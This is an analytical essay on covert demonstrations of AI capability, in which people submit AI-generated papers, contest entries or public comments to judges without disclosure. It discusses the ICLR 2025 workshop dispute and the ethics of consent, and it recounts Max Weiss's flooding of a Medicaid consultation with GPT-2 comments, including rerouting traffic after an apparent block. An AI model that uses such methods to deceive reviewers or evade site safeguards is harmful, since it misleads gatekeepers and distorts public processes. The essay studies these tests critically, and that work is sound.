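# Covert demonstrations of AI capability: their ethics and their value as evidence

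## What a covert demonstration is and how such tests differ

A covert demonstration of AI capability is a test in which someone submits AI-generated work to judges without telling them that an AI produced it, then reveals this after they have decided. The judges may be journal reviewers, university examiners or the jury of a writing contest. People run such tests to show how good an AI system has become, or how little an institution checks submissions. Critics object that the judges never agreed to take part, and people also disagree about how much a success proves.

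In a hypothetical covert demonstration, a team has built an AI system that does research on battery materials. The system produces a paper, and the team sends it to a journal under the name of one of its members, who answers "no" to the submission form's question about AI use. Two reviewers each spend a day on the paper and ask for one more analysis. The system supplies it, and the editor accepts the paper. A week later, the editor and reviewers learn from the news that the team has published the acceptance letter and announced that no human wrote any of the manuscript.

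### Undisclosed use, open entry and authorised blind tests

Until the announcement, the team acted as a cheat would have. Undisclosed use is passing off AI work as one's own for personal gain, with no plan to reveal it. Journals have rules against this. IEEE Access, an engineering journal, requires authors to state in the acknowledgements which AI system they used, for which passages and how heavily. But *Epistemic Infrastructures of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs of Generation* (2026) cites large-scale evidence that such policies have not produced reliable disclosure. In August 2026 Nihar Shah, an editor-in-chief of the machine-learning journal TMLR, picked ten submissions that he was about to reject and asked their authors for a conversation. He discussed seven of the papers with their authors, who could not answer basic questions about three of them, on such things as the problem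 setting or the notation, according to *AI代写论文露馅？* by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (2026). This is consistent with undisclosed use but does not prove it, and papers already due for rejection are weak evidence about submissions in general.

Unlike these authors, the invented team plans to reveal its deception, but nobody outside the team can see that plan. *AI-based fake papers are a new threat to academic publishing*, an article in Times Higher Education, describes a run of fake manuscripts that its writer had handled as an editor. The writer strongly suspected, but could not prove, that someone was using them to test an AI program. To the writer, a test and an ordinary fraud looked the same. A team that wants to be believed later could leave a dated statement of its plan with a third party before it submits.

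Some cases are borderline. In November 2026 the French novelist Philippe Jaenada said on the radio that he had used AI to write the book that had won him the Goncourt Prize the day before. Euronews (2026) reported in *Winner of France's top literary prize admits using AI for novel* that he did it to "play with reader". The timing resembles that of a covert demonstration, but wanting to play with readers does not clearly mean he was testing the jury.

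In an open entry, the entrant discloses the AI's role. Agents4Science, an online conference in October 2025, required an AI system to be the main author of every paper and the human co-authors to report on a checklist how much of each stage the AI had done. The organisers accepted 48 of 253 complete submissions (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025, *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*). Some literary prizes, such as Japan's Hoshi award, also allow AI. In 2026 the Hoshi organisers classed 491 of 2,107 entries as partly AI-created, according to Yu's running list of such cases, *Award-Winning AI Literature*. Open entries can still draw objections. When a French prize set out to honour machine-made novels, Dancey-Downs, in *Literary prizes are for writers, not machines*, thought that it sent the wrong message.

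In an authorised blind test, the organisers approve the test in advance and keep the secret from the individual judges. The best-known example is from 2025, when the Tokyo company Sakana AI and its academic partners sent three papers by their system, The AI Scientist, to a conference workshop with the organisers' agreement. By Yu's account, the organiser of a 2023 science-fiction contest in Jiangsu, China, invited Shen Yang to enter an AI-generated story and did not tell the judges. The story shared second prize with 17 others, and the contest gave awards to 90 of roughly 200 entries.

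A test run with permission is not necessarily blind. In 2026 Benjamin Skuse, a journalist at IEEE Spectrum, had AI tools produce two optics papers and gave them to IEEE Access, whose executive editor, Jenny Mahoney, had agreed beforehand to check them. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *記者用AI產出兩篇科學稿，IEEE期刊預檢發現引用問題* that Skuse removed the second paper's statement that AI had produced it and put his own name on it, as a covert tester would. But Mahoney knew that AI had produced the papers, so her check was not blind.

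### Peer review and acceptance rates

Most of the disputed tests concern peer review, the process by which journals and conferences choose what to publish. Journal editors or conference chairs first look at a manuscript and may reject it without sending it for review, which is called a desk rejection. The rest go to reviewers, specialists in the subject who usually work unpaid. They write comments, often with a score, and the editor or chair decides. In single-blind review, authors do not learn who the reviewers are. In double-blind review, neither side learns who the other is. Authors' names are hidden so that reputation does not sway the verdict. Blinding was never meant to hide whether an author is a person or an AI, and until recently reviewers had no reason to ask.

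The main burden of any test is the time it takes from reviewers. *Local AI pre-screening for human triple-blind peer review in health sciences* (2026) describes peer review as the way science allocates "its scarcest resource — expert attention", and every test paper uses some of that attention.

An acceptance rate is the share of submissions that a gatekeeper (the institution or person deciding what passes) accepts. Rates differ widely, even within one conference. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (Yamada, Lange and colleagues, 2026) notes that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference, accepted 32% of submissions to its main programme in 2025, while the ICLR workshop that received the AI Scientist papers accepted 70%. Agents4Science accepted 19% of complete submissions. Because passing peer review can be much harder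 at one venue than at another, an announcement that omits the acceptance rate leaves out much of the result.

Gatekeepers also check for things that have little to do with merit. For its 2026 conference, ICLR (2026) used software to look up the references in submitted papers. The software raised many false alarms, for instance over titles that authors had translated into English, so at least three people examined each paper with flagged references. The chairs then desk-rejected papers confirmed to have invented references. Such a check catches a common fault of AI writing. At Agents4Science, where everyone knew that AI systems had written the papers, a similar tool flagged at least one reference in more than half of the submissions. Reference checks would not catch the invented battery paper if the team had made sure that its references were real.

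### Testing the AI or testing the gatekeeper

Every covert demonstration can be read as a test of the AI or of the gatekeeper. It may test whether the system can do work of this standard, or whether the journal can tell what it has received and checks. Yamada and colleagues take the first reading when they call blind peer review perhaps "the ultimate and fairest test" of their system's work, a kind of Turing test for AI scientists. (In Turing's original test, a machine tries to pass for a human in conversation.) This reading depends on the reviewers judging papers well, whereas someone who submits a paper to expose lax reviewing assumes that they don't.

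In the invented case, the system could have received the same acceptance letter for a sound paper that two careful reviewers recognised as good or for a weak paper that two tired reviewers accepted without much scrutiny. A rejection would be just as hard to interpret. The paper might have been poor, the reviewers might have judged it badly, or somebody might have suspected that an AI wrote it and found another reason to reject it.

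The gatekeeper reading is also ambiguous, because it could concern a reviewer's ability to judge a paper or to detect an AI author. A reviewer who judges the battery paper correctly on its merits has done the job the journal set, even without wondering who wrote it. The Times Higher Education contributor argues that editors and reviewers are skilled at assessing scientific quality, but that few are trained to detect AI-generated fakes. Failing to detect an AI author is therefore weak evidence of careless reviewing. It counts for more where the rules exclude such authors, as they do at ICLR's main conference, but even there it mainly shows that the venue cannot enforce its rule. Yanan Sui, the senior workshop chair for ICLR 2026, admitted to Scientific American, in *An AI-authored paper just passed peer review. The scientific community isn't ready*, that conferences and journals usually lack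 reliable tools for detection.

To tell the readings apart, a tester needs more than the verdict. An independent judgement of the work's quality helps. So do control submissions, such as sound human papers, which go through the same process and show how the gatekeeper treats ordinary work. Exams already include this comparison because real students sit the same exam, so *AI generated exam answers undetected in real world test* (University of Reading, 2024) could report on both detection and quality. Markers missed 94% of the AI scripts, and the AI scripts earned higher grades on average than the students' own.

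Because the papers' origin was known, the IEEE Access exercise provides good evidence about the integrity tools but very little about what a busy, unwarned editor would notice. One tool flagged 12 invented references in Skuse's first paper, and another could not verify 24. Mahoney found no invented references in the second paper, for which an AI system had actually run computational experiments. She said the journal would have rejected it anyway for relying on preprints, which are papers not yet peer reviewed. She also noticed meaningless labels in the figures that the tools had missed.

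Testers who want to measure the AI have their own reason to hide the label, since it may change the score. *Disclosure Bias in AI Reviewers* (2026) compared how AI reviewers rated papers with different statements about AI use. A statement that AI had only assisted had no detectable effect, but every AI reviewer rated the paper lower when told that AI had done all the work. Human reviewers may behave differently. If they share this bias, though, the score of an openly labeled entry will reflect both the bias and the quality of the work.

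### The features on which the ethical argument turns

Similar tests can differ in who knew about them. In the invented case, only the team knew. In the workshop experiment, the organisers knew everything, and the reviewers knew that three of the 43 papers came from an AI but not which ones. At IEEE Access, the editor who did the checking knew. The tests therefore differ in how much they deceive people. A reviewer who knows that some papers are AI work can at least read with that in mind.

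Telling people about a test matters partly because it lets them refuse. In research ethics, informed consent means agreeing to take part after being told what the research involves. The preamble to the US *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (Federal Register, 2017) notes that subjects may be asked to give their time and assume risk for the benefit of society at large. The battery team's reviewers gave two days between them, and nobody asked for their consent. The usual worry about deception in research is that participants might have declined had they known the truth, according to Athabasca University's *Principle E*, a commentary on the American Psychological Association's 1982 principles. The workshop's reviewers could opt out, according to *The AI Scientist-v2* (2025). An organiser's permission does not by itself amount to the reviewers' consent, because the test uses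 the reviewers' time and judgement.

Deception is sometimes allowed in research. At most US institutions, an institutional review board (IRB), known in other countries as a research ethics committee, must approve research on people. It can waive consent, which lets a study go ahead without asking the subjects first. Oregon State University's *Research Involving Deception* lists the conditions for a waiver. The risk to subjects must be minimal, the waiver must not harm their rights or welfare, the research must be impracticable without it, and the subjects should get the full story afterwards whenever possible.

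That last step, debriefing, means telling people after a study that they were deceived, how and why. Athabasca University's *Principle H* quotes a textbook definition that gives its purpose as increasing their understanding and removing harmful effects of the deception. A press release does neither very well. The battery team's reviewers found out along with everyone else, and had no chance to ask questions and no say in how the team described their reports.

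Covert tests also differ in the quality of the work submitted. A hoax, or sting, is a deliberately false or worthless submission meant to expose a gatekeeper's failings, as in the well-known journal hoaxes. Accepting one is plainly a mistake, so a hoax gives clearer evidence about the gatekeeper than a sound AI paper does. It also does more damage if the tester loses control of it, because a false result in print can mislead people who never hear of the hoax.

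Covert tests also differ in what happens to a successful submission. An accepted paper may take a conference slot, a prize or a place on a course from somebody else, and once published it enters the record that other researchers cite. Withdrawing it before publication avoids most of this harm, particularly if the tester has committed to doing so in advance. Yamada and colleagues had agreed to withdraw their papers whatever the reviewers decided. The battery team had made no such promise, and by the time of its announcement it held an acceptance that it was free to keep or give up.

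Finally, someone usually gains from a covert demonstration. For a company promoting an AI system, an acceptance letter is good publicity and costs far less than a proper evaluation. Scientific American mentions two announcements of such acceptances. Intology claimed that its system Zochi had passed review for the main proceedings of a leading computational-linguistics conference, with humans verifying results and corresponding with the reviewers, and the Autoscience Institute said that its system had papers accepted at ICLR workshops. Profit gives the tester a reason to publish successes and leave out failures, though it does not make a result false. It also makes a covert demonstration more like undisclosed use, even though the planned reveal was supposed to separate the two.

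People who weigh these features reach three different conclusions. Some regard covert demonstrations as legitimate red-teaming, which means attacking or deceiving a system to find its weaknesses, although red-teamers normally have the owner's permission. Others regard them as harmful deception that uses the time and trust of people who never agreed to it. A third group would allow them only when the organisers have consented. *The AI Scientist Generates its First Peer-Reviewed Scientific Publication* (Sakana AI, 2025) takes this position, recommending that AI papers be sent through real peer review "provided one has permission from those managing such processes".

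## The case for testing institutions without warning

The first argument for covert demonstrations is that a warning changes how judges behave. A reviewer who knows that an AI paper is coming will probably read everything that month with suspicion and relax afterwards. The test then measures how well the reviewer works when on alert, rather than the everyday reviewing that the journal's readers depend on.

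A warning can also make judges worse. In *On Being Sane in Insane Places* (1973), the psychologist David Rosenhan described how healthy people gained admission to psychiatric hospitals by feigning a symptom. Staff at another hospital doubted that they would make such mistakes, so Rosenhan told them to expect one or more fake patients over the next three months. He sent none, but staff members picked out 41 patients as fakes and psychiatrists suspected 23. In *The Great Pretender* (2019), the journalist Susannah Cahalan questioned how honestly Rosenhan had reported the original study, so the episode is better as an illustration than as proof. If reviewers react the same way, a journal that announces a test can expect them to accuse some honest authors of submitting AI work.

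The argument so far supports only an authorised blind test. To justify deceiving the organisers as well, defenders must also claim that institutions have reasons not to learn that their checks fail. A journal depends on its reputation for careful selection, and an editor who authorises a test risks an embarrassing result. Governments can punish testers as well as refuse them permission. Xiao, Sellars and Scheffler (2025), in *When Anti-Fraud Laws Become a Barrier to Computer Science Research*, warn that officials may have both the means and the motive to use criminal law against researchers who probe public systems. In 2021 the governor of Missouri threatened criminal action against someone who had found and disclosed a leak of private data from a state website.

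Some gatekeepers agree to be tested, as IEEE Access and the ICLR workshop did. But those that agree may be the ones with the least to fear, so testing only with permission could make gatekeepers in general look better than they are.

Defenders add that people who cheat will not ask permission, so a realistic test shouldn't either. People do break the rules. ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference with more than 17,000 reviewers, assigned reviewers either to a policy that banned language models or to one that allowed limited help. In an anonymous survey reported in *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Dudík, 2026), 22.5% of respondents under the ban said they had used a model anyway, and 36.5% of those under the looser policy admitted at least one use it disallowed. Only 1,486 people answered, and rule-breakers may have been more or less willing than others to respond. *Epistemic Infrastructures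 of Science in AI Era Should Rebalance Costs* mentions documented cases of more serious cheating, in which AI-generated articles carried the names of real researchers who had not written them.

ICML, however, learned about its rule-breakers by asking them. A survey can show roughly how common cheating is without deceiving anybody. Defenders of unannounced attempts have a better argument when the question is how much cheating a particular check would stop, because a survey can't measure that.

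The remaining step is to weigh the burden of a test against its benefits. ICML handled over 24,000 papers, so one more would add little work, and the test would benefit all the people who rely on the gatekeeper's decisions. In *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished* (2019), Max Weiss makes this case for his own secret test of a US government website. "Democracy is not improved by silence and avoidance", he writes, while people with an agenda exploit the same weakness unseen. He also opposes criminal penalties for submitting comments by bot, partly because they would stop researchers from exposing such problems.

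The case for testing without warning looks strongest when only one company does it. Each additional company that covertly submits a paper adds to the burden and probably teaches the public less than the one before.

### The precedents and what licenses them

Defenders of covert testing can point to several long-established forms of it outside AI. In an employment audit study, researchers invent job applicants who are alike except in one respect, such as a name that suggests a particular ethnic background. They send the applications to real employers and compare the replies. The employers have not agreed to take part, and one who knew about the study could treat the applicants alike.

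Riach and Rich (2004), in *Deceptive Field Experiments of Discrimination*, justify this deception by the "general lack of veracity in the market-place", the social harm discrimination causes, and the method's superior accuracy and transparency. They reject deceiving the testers, whom researchers send to pose as applicants, because it may harm them and breaks the ethical standards of psychologists and sociologists.

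Other audit studies test public officials, for instance to see whether they discriminate among people who ask for help. Landgrave (2021) says these studies have provided invaluable insights but objects that they create unnecessary work for officials and mislead them about who is writing, what the writer is doing and why. Landgrave's own experiment, with state legislative offices, tried to minimize the deception.

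Mystery shoppers pose as customers to check on service. When a chain of shops hires them to visit its own branches, the employer has authorised the visits, and staff may know that they happen without knowing when. Researchers also use the method without an employer's authorisation. Xiao and colleagues cite a 2016 study by Haeder and others, who used "secret shoppers" to find out how easily people with health insurance could get care. The study does not mention telling the providers afterwards.

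Simulated phishing works similarly. A company sends its staff fake scam emails and counts how many people click. The company has authorised the attack on its own systems, though the employees have not individually agreed to it. Academic researchers have also sent such messages to strangers, which is much harder to defend. Xiao and colleagues quote one group of phishing researchers who conceded that if a study is identical to reality, "the study itself constitutes a real-world fraud attempt".

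In a penetration test, security specialists attack a computer system to find its weaknesses before criminals do. They often work for the organisation they are testing, or on its behalf. A contract normally sets out which systems they may attack, by what methods and when they must stop. The testers may still deceive employees. In two physical tests from 2010 that Xiao and colleagues describe, participants tricked staff to obtain identity credentials and enter a protected room. The researchers told the employees about the deception afterwards.

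An official body can test an institution covertly without the institution's consent and without relying on a private tester's judgement of the public interest. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal agencies for Congress. For GAO's *Patient Protection and Affordable Care Act* (2025), investigators invented 20 people and applied in their names for subsidised health insurance. They acted as ordinary consumers would, gave Social Security numbers that the government had never issued, and sent counterfeit documents where their test called for it. The target was the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs the federal insurance marketplace. GAO reports that the chairmen of three House committees requested the review and that the investigators followed a published set of professional standards.

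The marketplace approved all four applications that GAO submitted for 2024, and 18 of the 20 invented people had coverage in September 2025, with subsidies of more than $10,000 a month. GAO says that the results can't be generalised to all enrollees, but they resemble those from its tests for 2014 to 2016. This suggests that an institution can fail a covert test, receive detailed findings and still be failing a decade later.

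### Which precedent fits a secret AI submission

A covert demonstration bears little resemblance to a penetration test, even if it is called "red-teaming". The team in the battery example had no contract with the journal and no agreed limits, and nobody at the journal could have stopped the test. An authorised blind test is much closer to a penetration test because the owner has agreed to it. The team also has nothing like GAO's mandate, unless a body with authority over the journal has asked for the test.

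A secret AI submission most resembles an audit study. Both send a false application to a gatekeeper who has not agreed to receive one, and both are defended on the grounds that they serve the public interest and do little harm. The audit study is a respectable model for defenders of covert demonstrations, but many of these demonstrations would not meet its conditions.

Audit studies of hiring, which send employers fictitious job applications, are easier to justify than covert submissions of AI-written papers. They impose a smaller burden, since an employer can read an application in a few minutes, while a reviewer may spend a day on a paper. They also reveal discrimination by comparing matched applicants across many employers. A single fictitious applicant who got an interview would reveal nothing about discrimination, and a single accepted AI paper without control submissions is similarly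 weak evidence about reviewing. The harm under investigation also has to be serious. Discrimination has victims who can seldom prove their own case, because a rejected applicant does not see how the employer treated the others. Lax reviewing can do comparable damage in medicine, where a bad paper may affect treatment, but it is harder to make that claim for a minor workshop. Academics who study discrimination also do not usually have a commercial interest in the fictitious applicants, whereas those who submit an AI-written paper may be selling the system that wrote it.

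A university group could fairly say it was following the model of an audit study if it sent sound AI-written papers and matched human-written ones to a range of journals and published every outcome. Most of what justifies the deception in such a study is missing when a company submits one paper and announces its acceptance.

### Max Weiss's test of a public consultation, 2019

Weiss's experiment is probably the defenders' best case, because the public stake was clear and he planned the withdrawal from the start. But it used the smallest version of GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, so it isn't evidence of what current models can do or how well the website works today.

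Medicaid is the US public health insurance programme for people with low incomes or disabilities. In 2019 Idaho asked the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) for permission to change its programme, including by adding work-reporting requirements, and CMS invited public comments online. Agencies are legally required to consider relevant comments, and courts had already blocked similar changes in three states. Weiss was a Harvard undergraduate who had been working for a health care campaign group. He told the Harvard Gazette (*How I hacked the government (it was easier than you may think)*, 2020) that he had seen how much effort campaigners put into collecting genuine comments and realised that a bot could produce comments in bulk. His first reaction was that this "would be bad for democracy".

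Weiss trained the model further on 18,896 comments from earlier Medicaid consultations in 17 states, after replacing the names of places and governors with Idaho's. The model then produced 179,034 different comments. Weiss read 2,082 of these and kept 1,001 that were coherent and relevant, so the submissions show what the model could do when a person discarded about half of the comments he read. Some comments contained invented personal histories, such as 35 years as a social worker.

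Between 26 and 30 October 2019, a program on Weiss's laptop repeatedly filled in the CMS form, pausing at random to look human and to avoid overloading the site. After 897 comments, something appeared to block his connection. Weiss could not tell whether CMS or a contractor had done it. The program sent the remaining 104 through servers in Seattle and Frankfurt without further trouble. By the end of the consultation, his 1,001 comments made up 55.3% of the 1,810 that CMS had received.

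Weiss tested whether people could spot the fakes by recruiting paid participants on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Of 198 recruits, 108 passed a screening test by classifying at least five of six easy examples correctly. Each of the 108 then judged 20 comments, drawn from 50 of the AI comments and 50 that others had submitted, and earned a bonus for a high score. They were right 49.63% of the time, about as often as if they had guessed at random. They took most comments of both kinds for human, 69% of the AI comments and 67% of the others.

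This result complicates the argument from warned judges. The volunteers knew they were looking for bots and still did no better than chance. Weiss learned this without deceiving anybody. Secrecy mattered only for the other half of his study, which tested whether a bot could flood the website. Even there, a senior official could have approved the test without telling the people who ran the site. The volunteers were not CMS staff, however, and spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment. Officials with Medicaid experience might have done better, though Weiss's figures give no particular reason to expect it.

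On Monday 4 November, the first working day after the consultation closed, Weiss told CMS what he had done. He gave the agency a list of his comments with their identification numbers and times, and a separate list of everyone else's. He had also put one of ten short tags at the end of each fake so that CMS could check his account. He then formally withdrew all 1,001 fake comments. According to Weiss, CMS responded with understanding and supported removing them.

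The test also seems to have had some effect. Knight (2021), in *AI-Powered Text From This Program Could Fool the Government*, reports that CMS said it had added safeguards in response but would not describe them. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much its safeguards improved. The agency developing a new federal website for comments also contacted Weiss for advice.

### The duties that defenders accept

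Defenders of covert tests accept limits on how they deceive institutions. Weiss, for example, submitted only about 1,000 comments so as not to disrupt the site. Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues are more wary of such experiments, and in *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (2025) they look to medical trials that deliberately infect healthy volunteers. Those trials must use the lowest dose that works, and are acceptable only where no other method would give the answer. In a covert test, the smallest adequate sample depends on the claim. A few dozen comments would have shown that the form accepted automated entries, so 1,001 seems a lot for that purpose, but a few dozen would have missed the apparent block after the 897th. Similarly, a tester who submits only one paper to spare the reviewers can't report a success rate.

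Defenders of unannounced tests take the duty of prompt disclosure from computer security, where it is called responsible disclosure. Someone who finds a flaw reports it privately to the system's owner, allows time for a repair and only then publishes. Xiao and colleagues give the example of researchers who sent emails from forged addresses to see which providers would catch them, and reported every weakness to the provider concerned. Weiss notified CMS about six weeks before his paper appeared, and kept his submission program private so that others could not reuse it. The battery team did not warn the journal's editor, who learned of the test from the news. A private warning would have let the editor correct the record and speak to the reviewers first. The journal still could not have made a quick repair, as a software company can, because there is no simple fix for a reviewer's poor judgement.

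The tester must also withdraw the work before anyone relies on it. Weiss's lists and tags made this easy. Technology Science, the journal that published his paper, includes withdrawal in its outline of such a study. But withdrawal depends on the tester. If Weiss had fallen ill that weekend, CMS would have begun work on a consultation in which most of the comments were fake, many of them opposed to the change. A third party who held the tester's plan could remove that risk by alerting the gatekeeper on a fixed date.

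A test of an institution should not become an attack on the people who work there. In the paper, Weiss blames the website's design and names no CMS employee. People who covertly test journals seldom know who the reviewers are, but they do know the editor. If they publish a review word for word, colleagues may also recognize the reviewer.

Testers should not be the only judges of whether they have met these duties. Sen and colleagues recommend independent ethical review before a study begins. Weiss took advice on ethics from Latanya Sweeney, a Harvard professor, who told the Harvard Gazette that his work was "groundbreaking". She was also editor-in-chief of Technology Science, so her approval was not independent, even if it was well founded.

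## The case against deceiving reviewers, markers and judges

Weiss tested a government website, and by his account the agency that ran it took the news well. AI companies that tried something similar on academic reviewers in 2025 got a much angrier response.

### The ICLR workshop dispute of March 2025

In March 2025, three companies said that ICLR workshops had accepted papers by their AI systems. Sakana AI had asked for permission, but an ICLR spokesperson confirmed to TechCrunch that Intology and Autoscience had not (*Academics accuse AI startups of co-opting peer review for publicity*, 2025).

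Autoscience submitted four papers by its system, Carl, and workshops accepted three. TechForge's *Autoscience Carl* (2025) reports that people told Carl at certain stages whether to continue or stop, manually copied text from models that Carl could not reach, and corrected citations and formatting. For the first paper, they also helped write the related work section and polished the language. They reviewed the code and reran the experiments before submitting anything.

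The reviewers may not have been impressed by Autoscience's papers. Sakana AI, a competitor, wrote that reviewers had, on average, recommended rejecting the papers of an unnamed group whose description fits Autoscience. The papers had gone to a track for very short papers that aims to be inclusive, and the organisers accepted them anyway. *Startup Autoscience says its AI agent Carl just wrote the first academically ...* (Buntz, 2025) reports that Autoscience pointed out two differences. Workshops had accepted three of its four papers but only one of Sakana's three, and its papers had passed the organisers' final check, which Sakana's had not gone through. In April Autoscience announced that a workshop had accepted a fifth paper, a full-length one.

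Intology's system, Zochi, produced two papers. One proposed a way to train a language model for several tasks without improving one skill at the expense of another. The public version, *Compositional Subspace Representation Fine-tuning for Adaptive Large Language Models* (Zhou, 2025), lists one human author. According to its acknowledgements, Zochi was responsible for the hypothesis, the experiments and the writing, while people checked the results and code, made final edits and drew the diagram. According to *AI-authored papers*, a post on a forum about peer review, all three reviewers gave the paper a 6 or a 7. The other paper described a method of getting chatbots to break their safety rules over several turns of conversation. Intology boasted on social media of "unanimously positive reviews".

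Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, an assistant professor at UC San Diego, complained that companies were using peer review to evaluate their systems when "no one consented to providing this free labor". Ashwinee Panda, a postdoctoral fellow at the University of Maryland who was organising an ICLR workshop, said that submitting AI-generated papers without letting the organisers refuse them was disrespectful of reviewers' time. Alexander Doria, co-founder of the AI startup Pleias, wanted a regulated company or public agency to charge for evaluating AI-generated studies and pay the researchers who did the work.

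Before TechCrunch's article appeared, Autoscience had already argued that legitimate results belong in the public record whoever or whatever produced them. It also said that people should be able to tell purely AI-generated work from human work, and that it had withdrawn Carl's papers while conferences worked out their rules. Intology agreed that an AI should not be listed as an author and was discussing with the organisers whether and how to present its papers. When it announced Zochi's later computational-linguistics paper in *Zochi publishes a paper*, Intology said it had submitted only one to avoid overwhelming reviewers. In these statements the companies discuss credit, publication and volume, but do not answer the complaint that they should have asked first.

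Neither company obviously lied. Hertwig and Ortmann, in *Deception in Experiments*, find wide agreement among researchers that telling people something false is deception and that merely withholding information usually isn't. Researchers disagree about whether it is deception when people don't know they are in a study. The ICLR reviewers seem to have been in that position. They read papers without authors' names and presumably assumed that people had written them. The battery team is easier to judge because it answered "no" when the journal asked about AI use.

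### Unpaid reviewing as a product test

TechCrunch cites a survey by Nature in which 40% of academics said they spend two to four hours reviewing a study. If that is typical, three reviewers spend a total of six to twelve hours on a paper, and a thousand such papers would take 6,000 to 12,000 hours, or roughly three to seven years of full-time work by one person. NeurIPS, the largest AI conference, received 17,491 papers in 2024, so a thousand more would have increased its submissions by about 6%. These figures leave out the time of editors and organisers, and a journal review can take much longer.

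By the same estimate, Autoscience's five papers and Intology's two took up between 42 and 84 hours of reviewers' time, and probably less, since some of the papers were very short. That is a few hours each for perhaps twenty people. Human authors waste as much of reviewers' time with each hopeless paper they submit, and nobody accuses them of exploitation. So the hours alone do not make a single test wrong.

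The objection gets stronger as the number of papers grows. Eliot Cowan, Autoscience's founder, told Buntz that the company sometimes produced more papers than its own staff could read, and that he hoped eventually to run hundreds of thousands of automated scientists. According to the forum post, Zochi took a week at most to produce its paper on training. A company with such a system can use up reviewers' time far faster than a human research group can, and at very little cost to itself.

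nightingal3 (2025), in *The Promises and Pitfalls of AI Scientists*, suggests as a rule of thumb that reviewers shouldn't have to put more work into a paper than its authors did. The blogger, a researcher who reviews for such conferences, was writing about Sakana's accepted paper, found basic flaws in it within about five minutes and gave it 2 out of 10. Since Sakana had permission, an organiser's consent evidently does not guarantee that a paper is worth anybody's time. But the rule can't be quite right for AI work. A sound and important result deserves careful checking even if a machine found it in an hour. It would be fairer to ask whether the people submitting the paper have checked it as thoroughly as they expect the reviewers to. Autoscience could say that it had, at least for its early papers.

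Commercial gain makes the complaint about free labour more serious. Cowan said that peer review "builds credibility for the automated research scientists we're building". A year later, SiliconANGLE (2026) credited the ICLR acceptance with first bringing the company recognition, and Buntz (2026) mentioned the peer-reviewed research in the first sentence of *Autoscience raises $14M seed round to scale its autonomous AI research lab*. This doesn't show how much the acceptance helped with investors, but it was clearly worth something to the company, and the people whose judgement gave it that value got nothing.

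Doria's remedy would have been inexpensive, at $1,200 a paper for three reviewers working four hours each at $100 an hour. This objection is weaker against a university group with nothing to sell, and against anyone who tests exam markers, who are usually paid for the scripts they mark. But even when people are paid, it remains an open question whether they should have been asked first.

### Using people without asking them

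The objection that a covert test uses reviewers draws on Immanuel Kant's principle that we must never treat people merely as means to our own ends. This principle allows some uses of people. Every author uses reviewers to get published, and reviewers accept this because they want to help decide what their field should read. If an AI paper is a sincere attempt to publish something true, its reviewers are still doing the job they agreed to do, but they are also measuring a product without having been told.

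If the tester withdraws the paper after review, the reviewers' work serves only the test. Their comments will not improve a published article, and their verdict will not help anyone decide what to print. This puts a well-meaning tester in an awkward position, because withdrawal also keeps AI work of uncertain standing out of the literature. Autoscience protected the workshops' published record by withdrawing Carl's papers, but this meant the reviewers had worked mainly for Autoscience. Sakana also withdrew its paper, but its reviewers had known about the test.

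Worries of this kind are much older than AI. In the 1950s, according to The Psychologist, the psychologist Edgar Vinacke asked how to balance the interests of science against "the thoughtful treatment of the persons who, innocently, supply the data". Few psychologists deceived their volunteers then, but the practice spread during the 1960s. Herbert Kelman, one of its best-known critics, argues in *Ethical Issues in Different Social Science Methods* (1982) that lying to people is wrong even when nobody gets hurt, because it degrades them and deprives them of candour, choice and reciprocity. People who have a right to the truth can object to being deceived without proving that it injured them.

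Kelman accepted that an important experiment might justify deception, provided the researcher takes into account the long-term harm to society as well as the harm to the person deceived. He also observed that the people who stand to gain from a study are often not those who bear its risks, which fairly describes what happened at ICLR.

Cowan has said that Autoscience wants its system, Carl, to meet the ethical standards of a university experiment. He told Undark (*What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research*, 2026) that the standards built into Carl include a rule against using human subjects. Yet the company used the judgement of unsuspecting reviewers to find out how good Carl was. This made the reviewers part of an experiment, whether or not they were human subjects in the legal sense.

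Some of the reviewers whom Intology and Autoscience did not ask might have refused to take part. When Sakana asked whether Panda's workshop would take part in its experiment, he and his fellow organisers refused. Their refusal counts against the defence that reviewers would have agreed if asked, and that asking was therefore a formality.

Reviewers could have had reasons to decline other than lack of time. Julian Togelius, a computer scientist at New York University, welcomes AI tools that help scientists but told Undark that "automating ourselves out of the process is terrible". He was not talking about the ICLR dispute, but a reviewer who shares his view might reasonably decline to help a company that wants to replace scientists with AI. A novelist on a prize jury might just as reasonably decline to help improve a machine that writes novels. The Belmont Report, the 1979 statement of principles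 behind US research ethics, holds that people should enter research "voluntarily and with adequate information" (quoted in the Online Ethics Center's *Commentary On Do the Ends Justify the Means*), and a covert test denies reviewers and judges both the choice and the information.

Unlike the complaint about free labour, this objection applies to every covert test, however small, careful or disinterested. But it applies equally to audit studies of employers, which many people think justified, so it can't be decisive on its own. It does mean that the tester needs a good reason for not asking anyone's permission. Curiosity about how an AI paper would fare is not enough if a less deceptive test would answer the question. Slides on the NeurIPS website describe one such test, in which researchers put papers with deliberate errors through review at a leading AI conference and collected 79 reviews,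 with the cooperation of the programme chairs and the approval of an ethics board.

### Places taken from other entrants

How often an AI entry takes a place that a person would otherwise have won depends on the venue. The short-paper track that accepted Carl's work was designed to be inclusive and probably turned nobody away because of it. An exam with a fixed pass mark also displaces nobody, since everyone who reaches the mark passes. But an AI entry can displace a person in a contest with one first prize or at a conference with a limited number of talks, and that person never learns why they missed out.

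Defenders could say that this person lost to better work. That answer is reasonable if the rules allow AI work but poor if they don't, because people who entered a contest for human writers did not agree to compete with a machine. Withdrawing at once helps only if the organisers can still offer the place to someone else. A tester can avoid the problem by choosing a venue without a fixed number of places, or by withdrawing before the organisers announce the results.

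### Trust in anonymous review

Reviewers take much of a paper on trust. They rarely rerun an experiment, and in double-blind review they cannot consider whether the authors have a record of honest work. People who submit false papers to expose bad journals exploit the same trust that good journals need to function. *Stings, Hoaxes and Irony Breach the Trust Inherent in Scientific Publishing* (2016), by Al-Khatib and Teixeira da Silva, states this objection in its title.

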